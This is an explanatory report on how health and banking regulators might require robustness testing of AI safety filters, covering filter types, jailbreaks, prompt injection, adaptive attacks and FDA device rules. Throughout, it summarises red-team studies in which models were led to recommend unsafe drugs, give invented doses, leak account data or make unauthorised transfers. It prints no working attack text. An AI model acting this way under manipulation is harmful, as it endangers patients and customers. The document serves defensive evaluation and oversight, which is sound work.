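# How sector regulators might require robustness testing of AI safety filters

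## What is an AI safety filter, and what does testing its robustness mean?

An AI safety filter, often sold as a "guardrail", is a component that checks what goes into or comes out of a large language model and blocks, changes or escalates whatever breaks a policy. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write a plausible reply to whatever it receives. The same model can discuss chemotherapy, mortgages and burglary equally fluently, so a firm that offers one to the public usually wants a filter to keep it to the firm's own business. Public authorities already supervise hospitals and banks, where a bad reply can injure a patient or empty an account. They may reasonably want proof that the filter works, including when people try to defeat it.

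### Two cases

Two invented but realistic systems illustrate the problem. One is a hospital chatbot that gives advice about symptoms. Patients open it in the hospital's online portal, describe what is wrong, and learn whether to rest, book an appointment or go to the emergency department. Some real products are similar. Atlantic Health, an American health system, has put a chatbot called PatientGPT inside its patient portal (Pennic, 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*). A cancer centre is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites after a pilot (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*).

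The hospital's filter must stop the chatbot from setting a dose of a prescription drug, telling someone with crushing chest pain to wait until morning, giving instructions for self-harm, or disclosing another patient's record. It must also let through many messages that look alarming out of context, such as a parent asking how many painkillers are dangerous because a toddler has just swallowed some, or frank questions about sex, bleeding and street drugs. A patient who writes that she no longer wants to live needs a person quickly, and a flat refusal would be one of the worst replies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, floated a similar view of the risks in an August 2026 discussion paper. The paper treats software that directs a patient to seek emergency care as riskier than software that only displays a risk score, and raises the possibility that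 patient-facing functions carry more risk than those for clinicians, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The other case is a bank's customer assistant, which answers questions about accounts and cards and can also freeze a card or transfer money. Its filter must stop it from revealing someone else's balance, recommending a particular investment, telling a user how to get a payment past the fraud checks, or making a transfer the account holder didn't request. The filter must allow questions from a customer who asks how a common scam works because he suspects he is being scammed, and from a customer who wants to know why the bank flagged her payment as possible money laundering. Here too, the legitimate questions use most of the same words as the forbidden ones.

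### The path of one message

Suppose a patient types that she has taken her evening tablets twice and asks whether to worry. An input check examines the message before the language model receives it. The check can pass the message on, block it and return a standard reply, mask part of it, such as an identity number, or hand the conversation to a nurse. If the message passes, the hospital's software adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, and perhaps pages from the hospital's advice library. The model then drafts a reply. An output check examines the draft before the patient sees it and replaces it if it contains, for example, a new dosing schedule.

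The bank's assistant needs a further check that a chatbot that only talks does not, because some of the assistant's outputs are commands to other software. When the model requests a transfer, this check can compare the amount, the payee and the customer's confirmation with the bank's rules before any money moves. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot saying something harmful as a failure of content, and a system doing something harmful as a failure of authorisation. Filters built to judge text are poorly suited to dealing with failures of authorisation. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that a general text classifier's verdict on a dangerous command depends on the words around the command, not on whether the action can be undone.

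Some checks assess each message alone, while others assess the whole conversation. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati argue that harm in settings such as care and therapy often builds up over many turns, each acceptable on its own, and that most existing filters work on single inputs and outputs. This is a concern for the hospital because a patient who is getting worse may describe one mild symptom at a time.

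### Four kinds of check

The oldest kind of filter is a list of keywords or rules. It is fast and cheap to run, and an examiner can read it line by line. But it blocks a suicidal patient's message for containing the word "suicide" and lets through any dangerous request that avoids the listed terms.

Other filters use a small trained classifier instead of a list. A developer collects messages, labels them acceptable or unacceptable, and trains a compact model on them to give each new message a score. The deployer, meaning the regulated firm that puts the system in front of customers, patients or staff, then sets the score above which the filter blocks a message. Such a filter recognises only what its labelled examples cover. Many products include standard categories like hate speech and sexual content, but "no individual dosing advice" is the hospital's own rule, and a classifier trained without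 examples of it will not enforce it.

A third approach uses a second language model to judge the message against a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Young (2025) tested ten publicly available models of this type, from Meta, Google, IBM and others, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. These models handle context better than a keyword list, but they add delay and computing cost. They also have the weaknesses of other language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST, warns that attackers can target the detector too, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

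Finally, the developer of the chat model can train it to refuse certain requests. This training is not strictly a filter, because no separate component checks the requests. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), likewise counts only external mechanisms as guardrails. A test of the whole system should still include refusals, because *SoK* counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training. A bank that rents a model gets refusals designed for the general public. They don't cover the bank's rules on investment advice, and they may change when the developer updates the model.

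Most products combine several of these. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets a firm define a sequence of input, output and action checks, and Meta's LlamaFirewall bundles a jailbreak detector with other scanners, as *guardscope* (2026) describes. Terminology also varies. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, sorts content filters into three classes that only partly match the four above. A regulator who asks only whether a firm "has guardrails" will therefore learn very little about which filters it uses.

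### Attacks and tests

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to make a model produce output that its restrictions forbid. Prompt injection is an attempt to override the deployer's instructions by placing other instructions in the text the model processes. Vassilev and colleagues call an injection direct when it comes from the user and indirect when a third party puts it in something the model will read, such as a document or web page. A patient who jailbreaks the hospital's chatbot to get a dosage mostly endangers himself, but an indirect injection against the bank's assistant may come from a fraudster with no account there, and the victim is the customer using the assistant.

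Robustness has two meanings here, and evidence for one does not establish the other. Ordinary robustness is how well a filter handles the normal variation in users' messages, such as typing errors, dialect, second-language use and rephrased questions. Because users don't choose these variations to defeat the filter, a representative sample of real messages gives a fair estimate of how often it will fail. Adversarial robustness is how well the filter works when someone chooses inputs in order to defeat it. A filter that misses one phrasing in a thousand will rarely fail by accident, but someone who finds that phrasing can use it every time and share it with others. Vassilev and colleagues describe the two as average-case and worst-case performance and note that developers often have to trade one against the other.

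Tests can similarly be divided into static and adaptive. In a static test, the testers run a fixed list of prompts, written in advance, and count the failures. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds and changes approach. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the attacker can observe the deployed defence and revise the attack after each attempt. Static tests are cheap and repeatable, and they quickly show whether an update has broken something. But according to Narisetty and colleagues, the field mistook scores on known attacks for evidence of resistance to attackers, and earlier defences with near-perfect static scores failed once attackers could adapt.

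An adaptive test means little without two accompanying statements. The first is a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who controls at least one source of text that the system reads, knows how the defence works and can keep revising the attack, but cannot alter the model or the layer that enforces the rules. For the bank's assistant, a threat model would at least distinguish a curious customer at the chat window from an organised fraudster who plants text elsewhere. It would also record whether anyone can download the bank's filter, since an attacker could then study a private copy at leisure.

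The second statement is the attack budget, meaning the attempts, hours, skill and access that the testers were given. Readers can't interpret a success rate without it, because a firm could truthfully report a low or a high rate for the same model. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, which show indirect injections succeeding 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

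### Counting failures

Suppose the hospital's chatbot has only one filter, an input check, and testers send it 200 attack attempts and 500 legitimate questions. The counts below are invented.

| | Sent | Filter blocked | Filter let through | Chatbot gave a forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 200 | 170 | 30 | 12 |
| Legitimate questions | 500 | 20 | 480 | 0 |

The miss rate is the share of inputs or outputs that the filter should block but lets through, here 30 of 200, or 15%. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden result from the whole system, here 12 of 200, or 6%. It is lower because the chat model refused the other 18 attempts that passed the filter. A vendor who tests the filter alone can report the miss rate but not the attack success rate. If the hospital later moves to a chat model with weaker refusals, the attack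 success rate could rise to as much as 15% without any change to the filter. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocks, here 20 of 500, or 4%, and in a symptom service some of the 20 people blocked may be ill.

Someone also has to decide which answers contain information that should have been withheld. This grader may be a clinician or another language model, and the attack success rate is only as reliable as the grader's judgement.

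Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put an input filter in front of a small open model and sent it 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. The filter cut the number of harmful prompts answered from 527 to 17, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27. A tiered arrangement, which sent 79 of the 970 prompts on to a review of the output, answered 40 harmful prompts and refused 10 safe ones. Which is better depends on the service; a hospital might well prefer the tiered arrangement. Both sets of counts describe the whole pipeline on a fixed list of prompts, so they are not miss rates or forecasts of what a determined attacker would achieve.

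No filter can guarantee, for every policy, that it will block all forbidden outputs and pass all permissible ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, where a language model can produce any finite string, a filter can do both only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output violates the policy. A ban on transfers above a daily limit easily meets that condition, but it is much less clear that a ban on harmful medical advice does. The proof doesn't establish how often errors occur in practice. For most policies, the sensible thing for a regulator to ask about is the error rates under a stated threat model and attack budget.

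### Who supplies what, and what a regulator can do

Several firms are usually involved in one chatbot. A model developer trains the foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many products are built. A filter vendor may supply the safety checks, and another vendor may combine the two into a finished product, which a hospital or bank deploys. K Health, for example, supplies PatientGPT to both Atlantic Health and Novant Health, a health system in the Carolinas, according to Pennic's *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (2026). If two deployers set different policies or connect the product to different records, a test at one does not establish how the product behaves at the other. Similarly, the FDA's discussion paper leans toward the view that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and not just the foundation model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases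 Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

A sector regulator typically has authority over the deployer or the maker of the finished product, and much less over the model developer. It can review a product before sale, as the FDA does for many medical devices. That review may not cover the hospital's chatbot. Covington notes that the paper leaves open whether a given generative AI function counts as a device, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A regulator can also examine the firm, as is usual in banking, where supervisors read internal files, question managers and press for changes.

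Binding rules can require a test, but they take time to write and attacks change quickly. Guidance is faster to revise, and firms often follow it closely, but it does not bind them. The NIST taxonomy, for example, states that it is voluntary and lacks the force of law. FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, ranks below guidance. The agency's web page for the paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate expectations about evidence. The remaining option is enforcement after harm, through fines, orders or recalls. Enforcement needs no agreed test in advance, but it comes too late for the first patient or customer harmed, and investigators will want to know what the firm had tested before launch.

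## How well do test results predict whether a filter will hold?

The easiest evidence to get about a filter is its score on a public benchmark, a list of prompts that anyone can download and run. A high score shows that the filter recognises those prompts. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 help show whether a high score means much more than that, but most were done in a laboratory and very few involved a product in use at a hospital or bank.

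### Familiar prompts and new ones

In November 2025, Young tested ten public filter models on 1,445 prompts from five sources. Four were published collections, which supplied 800 harmful prompts and 500 benign ones. Young wrote the fifth, a set of 135 harmful and 10 benign prompts that no developer could have used in training. Each model received each prompt once, and a script classified its reply as "refuse" or "allow". Replies the script could not read counted as errors. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the ten models.

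| Filter model | All prompts | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Published prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 85.3 | 82.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 82.8 | 78.0 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 55.5 | 49.9 | 65.7 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 48.4 | 21.8 | 97.3 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Qwen3Guard had the best overall score of the ten filters but also the largest drop on new prompts, 57.2 percentage points. Granite-Guardian-3.2 dropped only 6.5 points. Llama Guard 3 passed nearly all benign prompts but caught only about a fifth of the harmful ones. A community version of an earlier Llama Guard passed 99.4% of benign prompts and caught 4.5% of harmful ones. A bank that installed either version of Llama Guard would get few complaints from customers and might easily conclude that the filter was working.

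Young suggests that the fall on new prompts may come from contamination, meaning that developers trained their filters on the published prompts or close copies of them, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. Benign prompts make up 38% of the published set and only 7% of the new one, so a filter that let everything through would score 38% on the first and 7% on the second. Counting only harmful prompts removes this effect. If both filters passed all ten new benign prompts, the share of harmful prompts caught by Llama Guard 3 fell only slightly, from about 22% of the published ones to 19% of the new ones, while Qwen3Guard's share fell from about 91% to 29%. The mix of prompts therefore doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's fall, which is slightly larger on this measure than the published figure.

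The new prompts also differ from the old ones in style. Many of the published prompts ask openly for something harmful or use well-known jailbreak wording, while many of Young's put the request in a plausible business or research setting. The ten models together misjudged 97% of the 28 prompts with a business setting. A filter whose developer had never seen a public benchmark might find these harder too. Young didn't test fresh prompts written in the old style, which would help to separate contamination from difficulty, since a filter that had merely memorised the published prompts should do worse on them. A deployer has reason to distrust the 91% either way, but would need a better test if the cause is contamination and a better filter if it is difficulty.

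A filter's catch rate on new prompts, reported with its false-block rate, is more useful than the main measure Young recommends, which is how little a filter's performance drops on new prompts. A filter that caught almost nothing to begin with, such as Llama Guard 3, would do well on Young's measure. Granite-Guardian-3.2 caught roughly half of the harmful prompts in both the old and new sets, and more of the new ones than Qwen3Guard did, but it gave the wrong verdict or none on a third of the benign prompts.

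The results also depended on how Young set up the filters. Changing the template that wraps each prompt moved the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B between 48.6% and 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one percentage point. A vendor's score may therefore hold only for the vendor's own settings. Two of the filters answered the harmful request instead of giving a verdict in 11.1% and 13.6% of their replies. Software that relies on these verdicts needs a rule for such replies, and the miss rate will depend on whether the rule blocks or allows the request.

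### Specialised filters and general models

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), a French study, raises a different doubt, about whether products sold as filters are the best tool for the job. It compared five specialised products with six general language models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The general models received a very short instruction to label each prompt harmful or benign. The study's benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with known jailbreak types. The tests covered only single inputs and took place in January and February 2025, so all the models are now old.

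GPT-4 performed best, catching about 87% of both direct and disguised harmful prompts and wrongly blocking 1.5% of benign ones. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, caught about 86% of the direct prompts and 80% of the disguised ones, but it wrongly blocked 18.9% of benign prompts. LLM Guard, an open-source product, caught about 80% of the disguised prompts and almost none of the direct ones. (The paper's summary table seems to have the headings for direct and disguised prompts swapped, since the paper's breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard catching close to zero direct requests.) A product like this detects disguises rather than harmful content. It might be useful as one layer among several, but a hospital that relied on it alone would fail to block almost all harmful requests that patients made directly.

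The BELLS score itself hides this weakness. It gives a quarter of the weight to the catch rate on direct prompts, a quarter to the catch rate on disguised prompts, and half to avoiding false blocks:

score = ¼ × direct catch rate + ¼ × disguised catch rate + ½ × (1 − false-block rate)

A filter that never blocks anything scores 0.5, and LLM Guard scored 0.70. Anyone reading such a score needs the three rates behind it.

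The general models' lead needs some qualification. GPT-4 supplied the first labels for the prompts, which may have favoured it, although people checked the borderline and harmful ones. More importantly for regulated firms, the general models did badly on the paper's "expert advice" category, which is probably the closest to a hospital's ban on dosing advice or a bank's ban on investment tips. GPT-4 caught 30% of these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20% and DeepSeek V3 only 3%. Llama Guard 4, a specialised filter, did best with 47%. The category had only about 30 prompts, and the instruction gave the models no policy to apply. A general model given the hospital's own rules might do much better, but the researchers did not test this.

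In tests, general models often answered questions that they labeled harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large for more than half. A separate check can therefore add protection even when it runs on the same model as the chatbot, although the two may share weaknesses.

Both of these studies used fixed lists of prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

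### Medical assistants under attack

The medical evidence mostly concerns language models without a separate filter, so it shows what could happen if a hospital relied on the model's own refusals. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran each three times per model with an attack and three times without, making 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. They counted an attack as successful if the model recommended an unsafe or inappropriate treatment at the fourth turn.

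The attacks succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models made such a recommendation in 4 of the 108 controls. In 69% of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later. Claude 3 Haiku resisted somewhat more than the other two models and refused all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. In October 2025, the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario with a refined attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then their developers' leading models, and succeeded in 14 of 15 conversations.

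These numbers are alarming, but the attack requires far more access than a curious patient has. The attacker must be able to alter the patient's messages on their way to the model, for example through malicious code in the patient's browser. The 108 conversations also repeat 12 scenarios, so they provide less information than 108 different cases would. The study did not include an output check that compared each recommended drug with the patient's record, which might have stopped the thalidomide advice even if the attack had misled the model.

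Attackers without special access can succeed too. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) covers 4,500 replies from a small open medical model, across five forbidden behaviours and six kinds of attack that a layperson could attempt. Among other failures, the model gave an invented dose of a blood thinner for an infant and agreed that someone in a prolonged epileptic seizure could skip the emergency room. Three independent graders agreed on which attacks and topics were worst but differed on how often the attacks succeeded overall. A hospital could therefore more safely use these results to decide what to fix first than to estimate how often the model fails.

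Such tests cost little to run. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes automated tests that change as the model responds, and reports computing costs of about $33 to $42 for four sets of tests, covering robustness (on 100 exam questions), bias, privacy and invented facts. A hospital would probably spend much more on clinicians' time to write realistic cases and check the grading.

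### Financial assistants under attack

In finance, researchers have tested filters as well as models. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models tools to act in 31 simulated workflows, such as approving loans and reviewing international payments. The workflows contained 107 known weaknesses, and the researchers tried eight kinds of attack on each, for a total of 856 attacks. They judged whether an attack succeeded by what happened in the simulated firm's records as well as by what the model wrote, which suits an assistant that can move money.

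Attack success ranged from 6.7% of attempts for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. A fraudster who can retry needs only one attack to work, and at least one of the eight worked on 26% of the weaknesses for Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher success rate per attempt, 7.4%, but at least one attack worked on fewer of the weaknesses, 21%. Which of the two is safer therefore depends on whether the attacker can try again.

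Yang and colleagues also measured how well three filters told the attacks apart from 107 legitimate business requests.

| Filter | Attacks caught (%) | Legitimate requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4 | 43.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1 | 12.2 |

Llama Guard 3 blocked a larger share of legitimate requests than of attacks, which is worse than blocking at random. No bank could run a service on these figures. In Young's test, the 8-billion-parameter version of the same filter wrongly blocked fewer than 3% of benign prompts, but nearly all of those prompts were everyday conversation. The two studies may have used different sizes or settings, but much of the difference probably comes from the requests. A false-block rate measured on small talk is little help in predicting how often a filter will block customers who are disputing a payment.

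Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts a test allows. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested nine open models with 989 prompts about financial misconduct. With one attempt per prompt, between 53% and 92% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. When a first attempt failed, a second language model revised the request using the graders' comments, and by the fifth round the success rate had risen to between 80% and 99.5%. These figures don't predict what would happen at a bank, because no bank would deploy a model with the standing instructions used in the test, which were to play a former rogue trader who explains financial crime without moral judgement.

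The change in attackers' success rate between rounds is more informative than its level. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano did best on single attempts, where attackers succeeded 53% of the time, but the rate reached 96% by the fifth round. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B started slightly worse, at 59%, and ended at 80%. A bank choosing between them on the first result would have picked the model that did worse by the fifth round. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the network company Cisco, also found that the ranking of leading closed models changed when attacks over several turns were added.

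A success rate counts a vague answer and a workable fraud plan as the same failure. Dimino and colleagues therefore asked graders to rate the severity of each harmful answer as low, medium or high, with weights of one third, two thirds and one. They reduced the penalty by up to a fifth if the answer carried a legal or ethical disclaimer. They conclude that longer attacks increase both the number of harmful answers and their severity. Their score can't quite establish the increase in severity, because it also worsens when more attacks succeed, but a bank would still benefit from recording severity separately from the success rate.

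Other tests set models up more like real bank assistants. Leal (2026), in *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable*, reports success rates from 1% to over 64% across 24 models configured for customer service. Some replies opened with a refusal and then disclosed the protected information, so a grader who looked only for refusal phrases would have marked them safe. Leal works for TELUS Digital, which provides outsourced services, and the article doesn't give the number of attempts behind each rate. A second edition covered 34 models, ten of which had rates below 5%, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Newer models were generally safer, but some did worse than their predecessors, so a bank can't assume that an upgrade preserves an earlier result. CXM's *Enterprise AI Has a Security Problem That a Single Test Cannot Solve* apparently covers the same 34-model benchmark,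 which it describes as having more than 620,000 prompts. It adds that some models blocked an attack nine times and failed on the tenth, a failure that testers would usually miss if they tried each prompt only once.

The choice of attacks matters as much as their number. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models with 100 scripts in which customers of ten service industries sought refunds and other concessions they weren't entitled to. Success depended heavily on the industry, and airline support was the easiest to exploit. In Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks*, a finance assistant received a low risk score of 11 out of 100 from a standard library of attacks, and none of the library's attempts to obtain harmful content succeeded. Tests written for that assistant then got it to reveal users' account balances and transaction histories. Palo Alto Networks sells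 security testing and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the example does show that a filter can block every attempt to obtain harmful content in a test while the assistant leaks data a bank must protect.

Few published tests cover assistants that real customers use. Blue41, a security firm, reports finding an indirect prompt injection flaw in a large European bank's assistant, which an attacker could have used to send customers convincing phishing messages. It helped the bank fix the problem. One case can't show how common such flaws are, but it confirms that they occur outside the laboratory.

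### What long testing can achieve

Some filters have withstood harder tests than a list of prompts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained input and output filters to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. The training examples were generated by a language model from written rules. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%, but Anthropic showed its robustness with artificial test cases rather than by repeating the lengthy human testing.

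A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), reports more than 1,700 hours of human attacks without a full universal jailbreak, and refusals on 0.05% of real traffic. The filter adds about 1% to the computing required, according to Anthropic. A check that uses very little compute reads the chat model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A bank that rents a model over the internet normally can't see that activity, so it would have to rely on the developer for this type of filter. The paper also counts the serious flaws found per thousand attack queries, which lets readers compare versions that testers attacked for different lengths of time.

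The 0.05% rate is far below the 30% in *FinVault*, but the two have different denominators. Anthropic's rate is a share of all traffic in the first week after launch, and most people who use Claude never ask about the dangerous subjects these filters cover, such as biological and chemical weapons. *FinVault* counted only business requests in the same workflows that it attacked. A hospital's chatbot is much closer to the *FinVault* case because its legitimate and forbidden questions are so alike. The hospital should not expect a false-block rate as low as 0.05% for the same strength of protection.

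Government testers have found that filters have improved but that none has been unbeatable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading developers' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But the effort required rose greatly between two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get dangerous biological information from the first and more than seven hours to get it from the second. AISI attributes such gains to extra layers of protection, including filters like Anthropic's, and to how quickly companies find and fix weaknesses.

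Filters have become harder to break mainly in a few subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI found the same unevenness and suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to protect. By that reasoning, medical and financial advice may be harder to protect, because they have many legitimate uses. If a bank is told that experts took seven hours to break its model, it should ask which forbidden requests they were testing, because getting the model to make an unauthorised transfer or leak a balance could take far less time.

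More capable models are not necessarily better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Mariaccia and colleagues found that more capable models were better at recognising harmful prompts, but recognising prompts on a fixed list is a different task from withstanding a person who keeps trying. AISI attributes the difference between well and poorly defended systems mainly to how much effort developers put into building and testing safeguards. Open models are especially hard to defend because anyone who runs a copy can switch off the filters around it.

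Even the hours of expert work needed to break a filter may not be a stable measure of its strength. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a computer may now be able to carry out an attack that took a skilled person most of a working day in 2025.

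## What must a maker of medical software show the FDA, and would that cover a filter?

The FDA can require evidence about a medical device before any patient uses it, so in principle it could require an attack test before launch. But this authority covers only medical devices, and a hospital chatbot may or may not be one.

### When software counts as a medical device

Under section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, among other medical purposes. The FDA infers this intent mainly from what the maker claims in labels, advertisements and instructions, and sometimes from the product's design. The same language model can therefore be an ordinary writing aid in one product and part of a medical device in another. Software that has a medical purpose but is not part of a hardware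 device is called software as a medical device (SaMD). A program that runs on an ordinary computer and marks possible strokes on brain scans is SaMD, while code that controls an infusion pump is part of the pump.

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition, in what is now section 520(o) of the same act. It excluded scheduling and billing software, and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease. It also excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if the software makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them, and does not analyse medical images or signals. A chatbot that gives the same recommendations to patients can't use this exclusion.

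The intended use of an open-ended product is hard to define. Slides by FDA scientists list this among the difficulties of generative AI, since neither the inputs nor the outputs have fixed limits. The safety filter partly defines the intended use. If a maker says that its chatbot does not recommend doses, that is true largely because the filter blocks such recommendations.

### Risk classes and routes to market

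The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Most Class II devices go through 510(k) review, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can use the De Novo route. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. More than 96% of AI-enabled devices have gone through 510(k), according to hospital industry comments reported in 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

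The review route affects how likely the FDA is to require a robustness test. In a 510(k), the maker compares its product with an older one, and if the older one offered patients a fixed menu of questions, nobody will have tried to jailbreak it. A product with different technology can still qualify unless the technology raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. A chatbot whose restrictions users can bypass through conversation arguably raises such questions. It would then go to De Novo review, where the FDA writes "special controls", requirements that bind the first product and every later one that cites it as a predicate. One De Novo decision that included an attack test in its special controls could therefore set a rule for a whole product type without new legislation.

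There is no clear precedent yet for generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them with generative AI. But according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency cleared a language-model product from a company called UpDoc through a 510(k) in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such submissions, describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by clinicians. The two accounts may differ on whether that counts as a generative AI device. Either way, UpDoc's product is a poor guide to how the FDA would treat a chatbot that composes its own medical advice.

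### What validation consists of

Suppose a company makes a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Verification checks that the program meets its specification, for instance that it accepts every listed image format and returns a result within ten seconds. Analytical validation checks that it processes data correctly and consistently, for instance that its measurement of a lung shadow matches an agreed reference. Clinical validation checks that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients, in this case that it distinguishes those who have pneumonia from those who don't.

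The test data should represent those patients. If the company plans to sell to rural clinics with old X-ray machines, images from one university hospital aren't enough. The test images should also be ones that the company didn't use in training. The company should set its acceptance criteria in advance, because a company that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always pass. If it decides beforehand that the program must catch at least 90% of cases and then measures 87%, the program has failed.

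The same steps work reasonably well for a filter that nobody is attacking. Verification would check that every message passes through the filter and that the chatbot sends no reply if the filter crashes. Analytical validation would compare the filter's decisions with clinicians' labels to measure its miss rate and false-block rate. Clinical validation would test whether patients who use the filtered chatbot get safe advice. Representative data is harder to obtain for attacks, because attackers don't choose their messages at random.

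Generative AI is hard to evaluate with this method even without attackers. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's view that evaluation methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, since the same prompt can produce different replies. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that makers normally derive acceptance criteria from design inputs, the written requirements that a product must meet, and that the FDA has not discussed how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. For a filter, the requirement would be the deployer's policy, and even a policy that sounds precise can be ambiguous. Two clinicians might disagree, for example, about whether repeating the instructions on a packet violates "Do not give individual dosing advice."

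### Changing a device after authorisation

A maker ordinarily needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is a poor fit for a filter, which may need an update the week someone publishes a new jailbreak. The main way around this is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In the original submission, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Covington notes that plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them and before the FDA had written guidance.

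A plan for the hospital's chatbot might allow the vendor to retrain its input classifier every month on newly discovered attacks. Each new version would have to resist the new attacks and all the old ones, and block no more legitimate questions than the version it replaced. The last condition matters because the quickest way to stop a new attack is usually to block more questions of every kind. However, the vendor has to foresee the type of change. If an attack arrived through uploaded documents and the vendor wanted to stop accepting uploads, a plan for retraining alone would not cover that change.

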